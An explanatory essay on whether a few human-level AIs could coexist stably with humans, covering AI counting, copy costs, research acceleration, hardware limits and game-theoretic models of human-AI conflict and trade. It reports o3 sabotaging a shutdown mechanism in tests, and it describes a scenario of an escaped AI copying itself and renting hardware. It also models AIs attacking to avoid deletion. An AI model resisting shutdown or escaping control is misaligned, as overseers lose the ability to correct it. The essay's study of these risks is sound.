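# Whether a small number of human-level AIs could coexist stably with humans

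## What "a few human-level AIs" and "stable" mean

AI safety researchers consider a scenario in which a small number of human-level AIs, each about as capable as a skilled person, live and work alongside humans. They disagree about whether this arrangement would last, and about whether people would be safer with several such AIs than with one.

Until recently, most discussion of advanced AI assumed that a single machine, far more capable than any human, would take control of the world before a rival could catch up, as the AI researcher Beren Millidge observed in a January 2026 blog essay. An AI of roughly human ability cannot simply impose its goals on everyone else, so the outcome with a few such AIs depends on how they and humans deal with each other.

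People in the field most fear a takeover, in which AIs permanently remove humans' ability to decide their own future. That could happen by force or through a slow transfer of control that nobody reverses. An AI is aligned if its goals are compatible with human interests, and misaligned otherwise. No developer can yet guarantee alignment, so a plan for coexistence has to allow for some misaligned AIs.

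### Human-level ability

A human-level AI is an AI that can do roughly the intellectual work a skilled person can do from a computer. OpenAI's founding statement (2015) used a slightly higher standard, "human performance on virtually every intellectual task", which also doesn't require the AI to have a body.

In late 2026, the leading models beat skilled people at many intellectual tasks but still trail them at others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) that models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". The length of the tasks they can complete is also growing fast. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) reported that AI systems could finish software tasks that take experts nearly five hours. It also cited measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the length of task that an AI completes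 half the time. That length had been doubling about every seven months, and more recently perhaps every four. If it kept growing at those rates after the article's publication in March, it would reach roughly 12 to 24 hours by December 2026.

Researchers call an uneven set of abilities "spiky". Beren points out that human abilities are spiky too, and that those of AI models are in some respects more even, since their knowledge covers nearly every field. Spikiness still matters for coexistence because an AI that equals a person on average may far exceed people at whichever skill decides a conflict, such as breaking into computer networks.

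Even with equal ability, AIs would also differ from humans in other ways. Owners can copy an AI but not an employee. AIs could also, in principle, pass their internal states to each other at the speed of computer links, which Beren puts in the range of terabytes per second, while a person speaks at around one word per second.

### What to count

AIs have no bodies to count, so the number of AIs depends on whether we count models, instances, lineages or something else. A model is the trained system, in practice a large file of numbers called weights. An instance is one running copy of a model. A lineage is all the instances that share a model family or training recipe. If a company trains one model and runs 100,000 copies of it, it has one model and 100,000 instances. If it then trains a smaller model by the same recipe, it has two models but still one lineage. It would be accurate to say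 that this company has two AIs or that it has at least 100,000.

Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, open their article with an invented case set in 2030. A householder lets Claude, Anthropic's AI model, speed up their home internet. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a service that runs on GPT-7. A cluster of small Qwen models probes the router, and Amazon's Alexa coordinates the work. Three months later the FBI arrives because some AI in the chain has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the Qwen instances no longer exist, and nobody claims the Claude build that approved the connection.

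The number of AIs that took part depends on how they are counted. There were eighteen instances of Claude alone. Counting by product name gives five: Claude, GPT-7, Qwen, Alexa and a mapping service called MeshBoost. Counting by lineage may give fewer, because the article mentions that Alexa currently runs on a custom build of Claude.

Arbel and colleagues propose counting agents by their goals. They define an agent as any entity or group of entities, conscious or not, that behaves as if it were pursuing one coherent set of aims. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, and the law needs to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is equally happy when either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes so that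 Betty can carry on, and the law has to punish both to deter either. Humans would face the same difficulty in deterring AIs, because threatening to shut down one instance would have little effect if ten thousand others would go on pursuing its goals.

Whether identical copies of an AI would be rivals depends on the kind of goal they have. Some goals are indexical, meaning they are achieved only if a particular agent achieves them. For example, a climber who wants to stand on top of Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend gets there. Identical copies with indexical goals could be rivals.

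There is little evidence about which kind of goal today's models have. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. The model resisted less when the instruction was about shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when they were told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. That may be right, but a sentence about never running again could also increase resistance whatever the model's attitude to copies.

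Even if we accept that AIs should be counted by their goals, the principle is hard to apply. Instances from different companies can work together so closely that they function as one agent. An agent's weights and memories can be replaced gradually until nothing of the original remains. Two copies can each inherit a different part of their predecessor's memory. Nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights, so observers have to infer them from behaviour, and two instances with different goals may behave the same way.

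Arbel and colleagues propose counting AIs through a new kind of company that humans own and AIs run. They argue that an AI manager with money and computing power to lose would share control only with AIs whose goals matched its own, so the company would become the unit to count. Until something like this exists, nobody will know how many AIs there are in this sense.

The number of separate AIs is probably well below the number of instances. AIs of one lineage are likely to share goals or flaws because their developers made them in similar ways. In a conflict, a thousand such instances might act as a single party. Separate AIs might also merge. In a post labelled "wildly speculative", Beren (2026) suggests that AIs could fuse into a "supermind" because they don't have the great difficulty communicating and coordinating that keeps human organisations from doing so.

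### One power or several

A world is unipolar if one AI shapes events, and multipolar if several AIs of comparable power do. Simon Goldstein draws this contrast in a draft, *The Polarity Problem*, about superintelligences, which are AIs far more capable than people. The terms need some adjustment for human-level AIs. One instance with the abilities of one skilled person could hardly shape events alone, so a unipolar world would have to be one in which many instances act together.

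The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a machine, a dictatorship or a democratic world republic, and it may contain many independent agents with different goals. One could also form without conquest, if all sufficiently advanced individuals came to hold the same values. By this definition, a world with thousands of separate AIs could still be unipolar.

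Beren distinguishes two kinds of multipolar world, which are ends of a sliding scale. In an "AI-oligopoly", a small number of distinct AIs compete in a semi-stable balance, while a "fully diluted" world has almost infinitely many AIs. Game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, suits a world with five AIs, because an analyst can ask what each would do if another broke an agreement. Economics or evolutionary theory better describes a population of five billion, where hardly any single AI's choice matters. A world with a few human-level AIs is an oligopoly if we count them by lineage or by goals, but it might look diluted if we count every instance.

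### Three senses of "stable"

Writers use the word "stable" for at least three different conditions.

In the simplest sense, "stable" means that the AIs stay few and stay at about human level. This is not guaranteed, because people can copy and improve software, and capable AIs might do so themselves.

Stability can also mean peace, in the sense that neither humans nor AIs would gain by attacking. This depends largely on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard attacking is compared with defending. Beren argues that if attack is much easier, a single misaligned AI could do immense damage. If defence is at least as easy, a population with enough aligned AIs could contain it, much as societies contain criminals.

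Peace can also break down over a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one cannot trust the other to keep it once power shifts. Suppose humans offer AIs a share of the world's wealth in return for peace. If the AIs will be far stronger in ten years, their promise now will do little to protect humans later, and humans may prefer to attack while they still can.

The third condition is a lasting human share, meaning that people keep their portion of influence over decades. People can lose influence gradually without being attacked.

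An arrangement is stable in the full sense if it persists because no party able to overturn it gains by doing so, and because it does not erode over time. Stability therefore requires both peace and a lasting human share. It does not require a steady population, though growth in the AIs' number or ability could upset both the peace and the human share.

An arrangement can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a treaty fixes the number of human-level instances at 100,000, and both sides would lose more in any war than the winner could gain. The population is steady and the peace holds. Suppose also that humans start out making every major decision in government and business, and that each year they hand the AIs 3 per cent of the decisions they still make, because the AIs are quicker. Without anyone breaking the treaty, humans make about 40 per cent of major decisions after thirty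 years and about 22 per cent after fifty.

Claims of stability in the literature often concern only the AIs. If no AI pulls decisively ahead, Beren expects "a somewhat stable AGI oligopoly" in which coalitions of AIs hold each other in check. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI of at least human level.) Such an oligopoly could last indefinitely and leave humans with nothing. Bostrom likewise thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable, which would include a bad one.

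### Where the question came from

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a chapter on multipolar outcomes, in which no single agent takes over. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the first part of that chapter, such a world might arise naturally or because people aimed for it on grounds of safety. Most of the discussion that follows concerns harm that requires no attack, such as cheap machine workers pushing human wages down, perhaps below subsistence, while the owners of capital become very rich. Bostrom was considering digital minds that multiply quickly, some of them superintelligent, so his picture applies only loosely to a few human-level AIs.

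The founders of OpenAI treated the number of AIs as a strategic choice. In a May 2015 message in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes an account of a dinner at which the founders asked whether a small number of AI systems controlled by big corporations or a large number of independent ones would be safer. They chose the large number because they thought competing systems would act as checks and balances on each other.

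In December 2015, OpenAI announced that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", as Conn (2015) quoted it that day in *OpenAI Announced*. OpenAI's website now omits "safely" from the sentence.

Musk and Altman defended the idea in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, quoted at length in Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). When Levy asked whether they might be arming some Dr. Evil, Altman replied that most humans are good and can contain the rest, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. If a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else went wrong, nothing could counteract it. *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, by Turchin and Denkenberger, lists a similar possible safeguard, a net of AIs that acts as "AI police" against any rogue AI. But Musk and Altman were arguing for many AIs and rejected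 having only a few. Their argument applies to a few AIs only if those few could restrain one another as many might.

Beren reports that people have generally thought a world with many AIs even worse for alignment than a world with one, because nobody can make sure that all of them are aligned, and because competition may weaken the good behaviour of those that are. Alexander, a blogger who writes on AI risk, objected in 2015 to OpenAI's plan to publish its work openly. He argued that open publication would let the most careless developer set the pace, and that people who debate who gets to use a powerful AI assume that someone can control it. He accepted that if AI moved slowly through the human range of ability, there would probably be many roughly equal AIs, and that OpenAI's plan made the most sense in such a world, but he expected AI to pass through that range very fast.

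## Whether a few AIs would stay few and stay human-level

Even if nobody attacked anybody, a small population of human-level AIs could multiply or, as Alexander expected, improve beyond human level. The evidence on both possibilities is mostly estimates of computing power and measurements of current models.

### How many copies the hardware could run

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* on his blog, Cold Takes. He argued that human-level AIs could become numerous enough to overpower humanity without being superintelligent, and he estimated how many there could be soon after the first one. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so a developer with the hardware to train one human-level AI could also run a great many copies.

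Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress by comparing artificial neural networks with biological brains. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. It could instead run roughly 300 million copies for a year, or 1.2 billion for three months.

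A workforce of that size would be more than 1,000 times as large as Google's and equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expected it to grow. Copies that did paid work could earn money to rent more hardware, and copies that did research could find ways to run each copy on less hardware.

Karnofsky's estimate is now dated. It assumed a single training run of 10³⁰ FLOP in about 2036. At 2021 prices, that run would have cost around $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output, so only a government could have paid for it unless prices fell sharply. Models that beat skilled people at many tasks have arrived about a decade sooner, and their training runs were much smaller. One outside guess is that Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in 2026, took 10²⁷ FLOP to train. At the compute per copy that Karnofsky assumed, 10²⁷ FLOP would run only about 300,000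 copies for a year.

In the more recent *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that the hardware used to train a very capable model could run millions of instances of it, given the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. Each instance would take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. One million of them could then do the work of 10 million to 100 million people, though Amodei warns that the physical world and other software might slow them down. This workforce is not far from Karnofsky's in size, but it consists of fewer, faster copies.

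Neither figure is a count of AIs at work today, and there appears to be no public count. Revenue is an indirect indicator. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualized rate of 8-fold in 2026. If the price per task fell over the same period, the amount of work AIs do grew even faster than revenue. AIs are therefore already numerous if each instance counts as one, and their owners make money by running more.

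The leading AIs still come from only a few lineages. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI shared the top score in October 2026, with Google's best model close behind. But the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. If that lag holds, anyone with enough hardware could run something similar to the first human-level AI less than a year after it was built.

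### One AI among idle computers

Karnofsky also thought that deliberately running human-level AI on only a tiny part of the available computing power could be even more dangerous than mass use. He described this situation with an image from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Anyone who can buy or rent computing power can use it to run AIs, and when few AIs exist, most of that power is available to a newcomer. A single AI that escaped its owners' control could make a few copies of itself, earn money, rent more hardware and repeat the process. Karnofsky expected this to be hard to detect, and he doubted that rivalry among AI owners would prevent it if the AIs were willing to side with each other.

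Whether a few human-level AIs would stay few depends partly on security and partly on money, and the price of running a copy matters a great deal. If a copy costs $4 an hour to run and earns $40, each hour's profit pays for nine more hours of running, so the population can grow as fast as the copies find hardware and customers. If running the copy costs $40 an hour, nothing is left over to pay for a second one. A fugitive AI would probably also have to work for less than the going rate, since it could not tell customers what it was.

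### What it costs to run one

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that early human-level AIs might be scarce and expensive. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he started from reports that ever larger training runs were bringing only modest gains. Developers had begun to get better results by using more inference, the computing a model does while it runs, on each task. Ord suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a tenfold increase in inference improves ability about as much as a fivefold increase in the size of the training run. By that rule, using 100 times as much inference is worth a training run about 25 times as large.

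If each copy needs 100 times as much computing power, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, which reduces Karnofsky's figure from 300 million to 3 million. If the developer also trained the model with a twenty-fifth of the computing power, and owned correspondingly less hardware, the number would fall to about 120,000.

Such copies would also cost more. Ord thought the first human-level AIs might cost more per hour than the people they could replace, in which case their owners would have no profits to spend on running more. Researchers could then study the AIs and show them to world leaders before the AIs changed society much. High running costs would also hold back a thief who stole a model's weights, as well as Karnofsky's escaped AI.

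Ten months later, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart showing how the length of task a model can complete grows as the model spends more. He calculated each model's cost per hour of human work replaced and compared it with $120 an hour for a software engineer. At their cheapest, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour for xAI's Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. They cost far more near the limits of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. On tasks of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising along with ability, though he suspected the chart overstated the prices of OpenAI's models.

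In 2026, calculations from METR's records of individual runs suggested the opposite. On tasks of about the length at which each model succeeds half the time, successful runs cost roughly 3 per cent of what a person would have charged, and this percentage was no higher for newer models than for older ones. Even with spending capped at one thirty-second of the human price, the length of task that models could complete doubled about every three months.

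The two results differ mainly because of how Ord calculated hourly cost. He took the budget a model needed to reach its best performance, which a few very long tasks had pushed up, and divided it by the length of a much shorter task. For GPT-5, his method implies a budget of more than $10 for tasks of one to two hours, but the model's median successful run on such tasks cost $1.29.

The run-by-run figures are probably the better guide to what the work costs. They have their own bias, because models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, but adding the failed runs raised some models' costs and produced no upward trend. At 3 per cent of the human price, work that takes a $120-an-hour engineer one hour costs $3.60. In software, at least, the expensive early period that Ord described has not appeared. It could still come with the first AI that equals a skilled person at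 everything, since no such AI has a price yet.

Long projects are harder to automate cheaply. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* builds on Ord's suggestion that an AI has a constant chance of failing in each hour of work. An AI that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would then succeed a quarter of the time on 32-hour tasks, and about once in 1,400 attempts on a working month of 167 hours. Its cost per success would rise exponentially with the length of the job, while a person's wages rise in proportion to it. The updated version of the essay instead assumes that an AI becomes less likely to fail the longer it has kept going, which makes the cost rise more slowly. It also identifies human checking, rather than computing, as the main cost of complex tasks, and predicts that AIs will start completing month-long projects half the time in about January 2029.

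That date now looks late, because *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the length of task AIs can complete is growing about tenfold a year, which would take it from 16 hours to a working month in roughly twelve months. This estimate is uncertain, since the same post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. As long as AIs' work needs checking, people can usefully employ only a limited number of them. The need for checking would be less of an obstacle to an escaped AI that could fail often without serious consequences.

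Weak demand could also keep numbers down for a while. Nobody knows how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers who arrive within a year. A new drug or machine has to be tested, approved and manufactured before it earns anything, and by then rival developers may have human-level AIs of their own. Governments might claim the hardware for military work. These are good reasons to doubt that all of Karnofsky's 300 million AIs would appear at once, but even one percent of that number would be 3 million skilled AIs.

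### How long they would stay human-level

Ord pointed out that developers could also spend the extra inference during training, which might lead to very fast improvement. His example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. DeepMind began with a model that judged positions without searching ahead. It then had two copies play 25,000 games against each other, each consulting the model thousands of times to search through possible moves. The search made the play stronger but slower. DeepMind next trained a new model to predict the results of the search directly, so it could play better with less searching, and repeated the process. This works well for Go because every game has a clear winner. A computer can also check answers in much of mathematics and programming, but not in many other kinds of skilled work.

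Human-level AIs could also do AI research, and so help build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, gives evidence on how far this has already begun. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

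The main public evidence is a set of scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

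Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The scores that were published come largely from tasks with clear answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who saw only Anthropic's released models could believe that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

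Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers. AI models improve because developers use more computing and because they find better methods. If each had supplied half of the progress, and computing is growing no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

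Better methods come from researchers' labour and from experiments that need computing. In Cotra's simple economic model, the two matter about equally, so if the supply of computing stays the same, researchers must get four times as much done to double their rate of discovery and nine times as much to triple it. Researchers also use up the easiest ideas first, which raises the requirement further. Cotra settles on a speed-up of perhaps ten times and calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve, though people sometimes misjudge how much a tool helps them.

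Google DeepMind had come to a different conclusion about its own work in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the process, but humans remained involved.

METR and DeepMind could both be right, because they studied different companies and Anthropic may rely on AI more. But the evidence for a doubling comes from one developer over one year.

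Forecasters have nevertheless given METR's assessment a lot of weight. The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, its members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. This is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Before the assessment, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

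In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. A shift this large within three months rests heavily on METR's estimate. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also found, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in the group's earlier scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent. In that scenario, AI moved from the full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 per cent of that speed, the same progress would take from late 2027 to the middle of 2029, so AIs would spend only a year or two near human level.

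The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait and doubts that automating AI research would set off an intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their successors faster and faster.

Some recent tests fit the slower view. Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and Mantell and Stewart report that the models could not yet automate those jobs. Yet within six months the best models went from struggling to win the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 per cent of their runs at its basic difficulty. If Erdil is right, people will have many more years with AIs that match them at only some work. But neither forecast gives a reason to expect AIs to stop improving once they reach human level.

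### What people would have to restrict

To keep AIs few, people would have to control hardware, because copying the software costs almost nothing. A cap on licensed instances would not be enough, because the danger in Karnofsky's small-number case comes from idle computers that could run more copies. An enforcer would therefore need to know where the world's advanced chips are and what each large group of them is running.

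The United States already restricts who can buy such chips, but some get past the controls. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that at least two Chinese data centres had some of Nvidia's most powerful chips, which the US had not approved for export to China. In November 2026, Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the US tightened its rules. Export controls affect who owns the chips, but a limit on the number of AIs would also have to govern what owners do with them, including owners in the United States.

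A fixed limit on hardware would also allow more AIs over time. Ord reports that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 had been falling about fourfold a year, thanks to better methods and chips. If running costs fell as quickly, a budget that pays for 1,000 human-level AIs today would pay for about a million in five years.

Keeping AIs at human level would be harder still. Many existing proposals identify dangerous models by the amount of computing used to train them, and the European Union's AI Act sets its line at 10²⁵ FLOP. Ord argues that heavy use of inference undermines this approach. A model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP falls below the line, but with 10,000 times the usual inference it might perform like a model trained on 10²⁷. Inference can also be spread across many sites, whereas a big training run works best in one large data centre that inspectors can find. A regulator would have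 to watch training, inference and research into better methods, and would need some way to tell when a model had crossed the line. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

AI companies are poorly placed to enforce such limits on themselves. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company called it plausible that the factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July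 models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Some of the companies want outside rules. Brinsa notes that in September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic's call for binding AI rules marks a threshold* that Anthropic and OpenAI told the British Parliament that voluntary pledges were not enough. He also cites a Reuters report that both companies had sought control over what their outside evaluators publish. Rules would be hard to enforce if inspectors needed a company's permission to report its violations.

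That leaves governments to impose a limit. A single government can bind the companies on its own territory, but a developer elsewhere could still build more AIs, or better ones. The United States, China and any other country that hosts a large share of the world's chips would all have to join, and they would have to keep inspecting each other for as long as the limit was meant to last. Each would also be giving up AI workers and weapons, even though another country might be breaking the agreement in an undiscovered data centre.

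## Models of bargaining and war between humans and AIs

If governments cannot limit how many AIs there are or how capable they become, people will have to live alongside AIs whose goals may conflict with theirs. Whether this leads to war depends partly on what each side could gain by attacking. Several writers have studied this using political scientists' models of war between countries, treating humanity as one player and AIs as the other.

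### Why each side would attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from current law, under which an AI is its owner's property. It considers AIs that have their own goals, can anticipate what people will do, and are neither weak enough to control easily nor strong enough to be sure of winning a war. A company has good reason to replace such an AI. For example, if the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, a model with an 80 per cent overlap is worth much more to the company, and the law lets it delete the old model whenever it likes. The AI cannot pursue its goals once it is deleted, so it has reason to resist, and governments would probably side with the company. The company gets most of the benefit of the shutdown, while everyone shares the risk that the AI fights back.

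In the model, each side either attacks or ignores the other. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently. For humans, that includes shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. Neither side has much reason to attempt anything smaller, because the other could recover and strike back. Salib and Goldstein give the four possible outcomes these values:

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
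|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | Humans 1,000, AIs 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | Humans 3,000, AIs 3,000 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. If the AIs ignore the humans, the humans get 3,000 by ignoring them too, but 5,000 by attacking. If the AIs attack, the humans get nothing by ignoring them and 1,000 by attacking. Attacking is therefore the humans' dominant strategy, meaning that it leaves them better off whatever the AIs do. The same is true for the AIs. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

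The result depends heavily on the assumption that attack is easier than defence. Suppose a lone attacker could expect a payoff of only 2,500, because defenders usually held out. Each side would then prefer to ignore the other if it trusted the other to do the same, so peace would be possible. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape, so their model is better read as a bad case to prepare for than as a forecast.

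Threats of punishment would do little to deter AIs in this position, since they already expect deletion. In Salib and Goldstein's model, a law against deleting AIs keeps the peace only as long as humans exploit them. The law still lets people make AIs work for them nearly all the time. AIs that obey get a payoff of 1,500, compared with 1,000 for rebelling, and humans get 3,500, compared with 3,000 for leaving the AIs alone. If humans left the AIs to their own goals, the AIs could get 5,000 by attacking.

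The peace is also fragile. Obedient AIs must get more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, so the two sides need more than 4,000 to share. If a lone attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is too little to share, and no amount of protection will keep the peace. The AIs may also doubt that the protection will last. Humans give something up every day to maintain it, so they always have a motive to withdraw it, and AIs that foresee this have a reason to attack first.

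### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs some of the rights that companies already have, namely to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages it. An AI might then develop a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. Courts can enforce a contract for one vaccine, but they couldn't enforce a contract never to attack, because a successful attacker would leave no courts standing.

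In their example of a single sale, each party gets 1 if there is no deal and 3 from an honest exchange. Without enforceable contracts, a party that cheats an honest partner gets 5 and the partner gets 0, so both would cheat and no sale takes place. If a court makes a cheating party pay damages, cheating yields only 2, so both parties keep their word.

Each round of trade earns a side only 3, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack, but the sides can trade repeatedly, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 rounds, each side has gained 5,001. Two sides that expect to trade for at least that long therefore gain more from peace than from conquest.

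This calculation leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, either from impatience or because the player may not survive to enjoy them. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would in general only increase the number of rounds needed. With their numbers, that is true only for players who discount very little. If each round counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, endless trade at 3 a round is worth only 300, so no number of rounds will reach 5,000. To exceed 5,000, either trade must yield more than 50 a round, or, at 3 a round, each round must count for more than 99.94 per cent of the one before. If a round takes a day, the second condition means that players discount gains a year away by less than about 20 per cent. An AI that expects its owner to replace it within the year would discount those gains far more.

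The peaceful result also requires that nobody knows when trade will end. If players know which round is the last, they have reason to attack in that round, which gives the other side reason to attack in the round before, and so on back to the first round. People who expect AIs to outgrow them within a few years may think they know roughly when the last round will come.

Even when trade is worth more than conquest, war remains possible. A side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, which yields 1,000, than by continuing to trade, which yields nothing. Peace requires less trust when trade is worth more. If trade is worth 5,001 to each side, each must be 99.9 per cent sure that the other will keep the peace. If it is worth 6,000, a 50 per cent chance is enough, and at 15,000, about 9 per cent is enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights would help even if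 it did not change the payoffs, because it would show the AIs that humans intended to cooperate.

They also cite evidence that trade makes people less violent towards each other. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make it plausible that trade reduces violence in general, but none of the groups studied could copy its members or sharply increase their abilities within a year.

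### What people would have left to sell

Trade keeps the peace only while humans have something that AIs want. At first that could be land, energy or computers. But Salib and Goldstein accept that once the AIs had bought what they needed, peace would depend on the value of human labour. Many people expect that value to disappear when AIs can do every job better than humans.

Human-level AIs would still need people for physical work such as repairing the power supply. For the period after AIs overtake people at physical work too, Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worth hiring someone less skilled than yourself. They give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty, even though Betty is slower, because doing the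 return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

An AI could gain from hiring people even if it were better than them at everything, including server maintenance. Salib and Goldstein imagine such an AI that cares only about finding prime numbers. It is not short of time, because it can run more copies of itself, but it may be short of chips. Human bodies do not run on chips, so the AI could hire people to look after its servers and use the chips it saved to find more primes. It could pay them with something it can produce easily, such as a vaccine formula.

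If the AI is short of energy, the argument fails, because people need energy too. An AI that can do the maintenance with less energy than a human worker uses has no reason to hire one. Salib and Goldstein write that it would have an incentive to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark". They add that a more capable AI might end the shortage by building fusion reactors, and could then be short of chips again.

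Even where the principle holds, it does not guarantee a living wage. An AI will pay a person no more than the value of the chip time the person saves. As factories make more chips, that value may fall towards the cost of making and powering them. If a machine can do a day's maintenance with $2 worth of chips and electricity, a human worker cannot earn more than $2 for the same job. Salib and Goldstein claim only that trade could last much longer than people expect, not that it will last forever.

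### Whether AIs would end up owning nearly everything

AIs that can own property might become very rich. They can work day and night, and if they reinvest what they earn, they may come to own nearly everything. They could then buy weapons or fund research that makes them more capable.

Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI able to defeat humanity would have reason to do so only if it gained more from war than from trade. War would use up resources and destroy factories and data centres, and people facing defeat might wreck whatever was left. An AI could ignore these losses only if it could win quickly, with little damage and almost no risk of defeat. They also think people could become immensely wealthy by trading with AIs, much as some poor countries grew rapidly by trading with rich ones.

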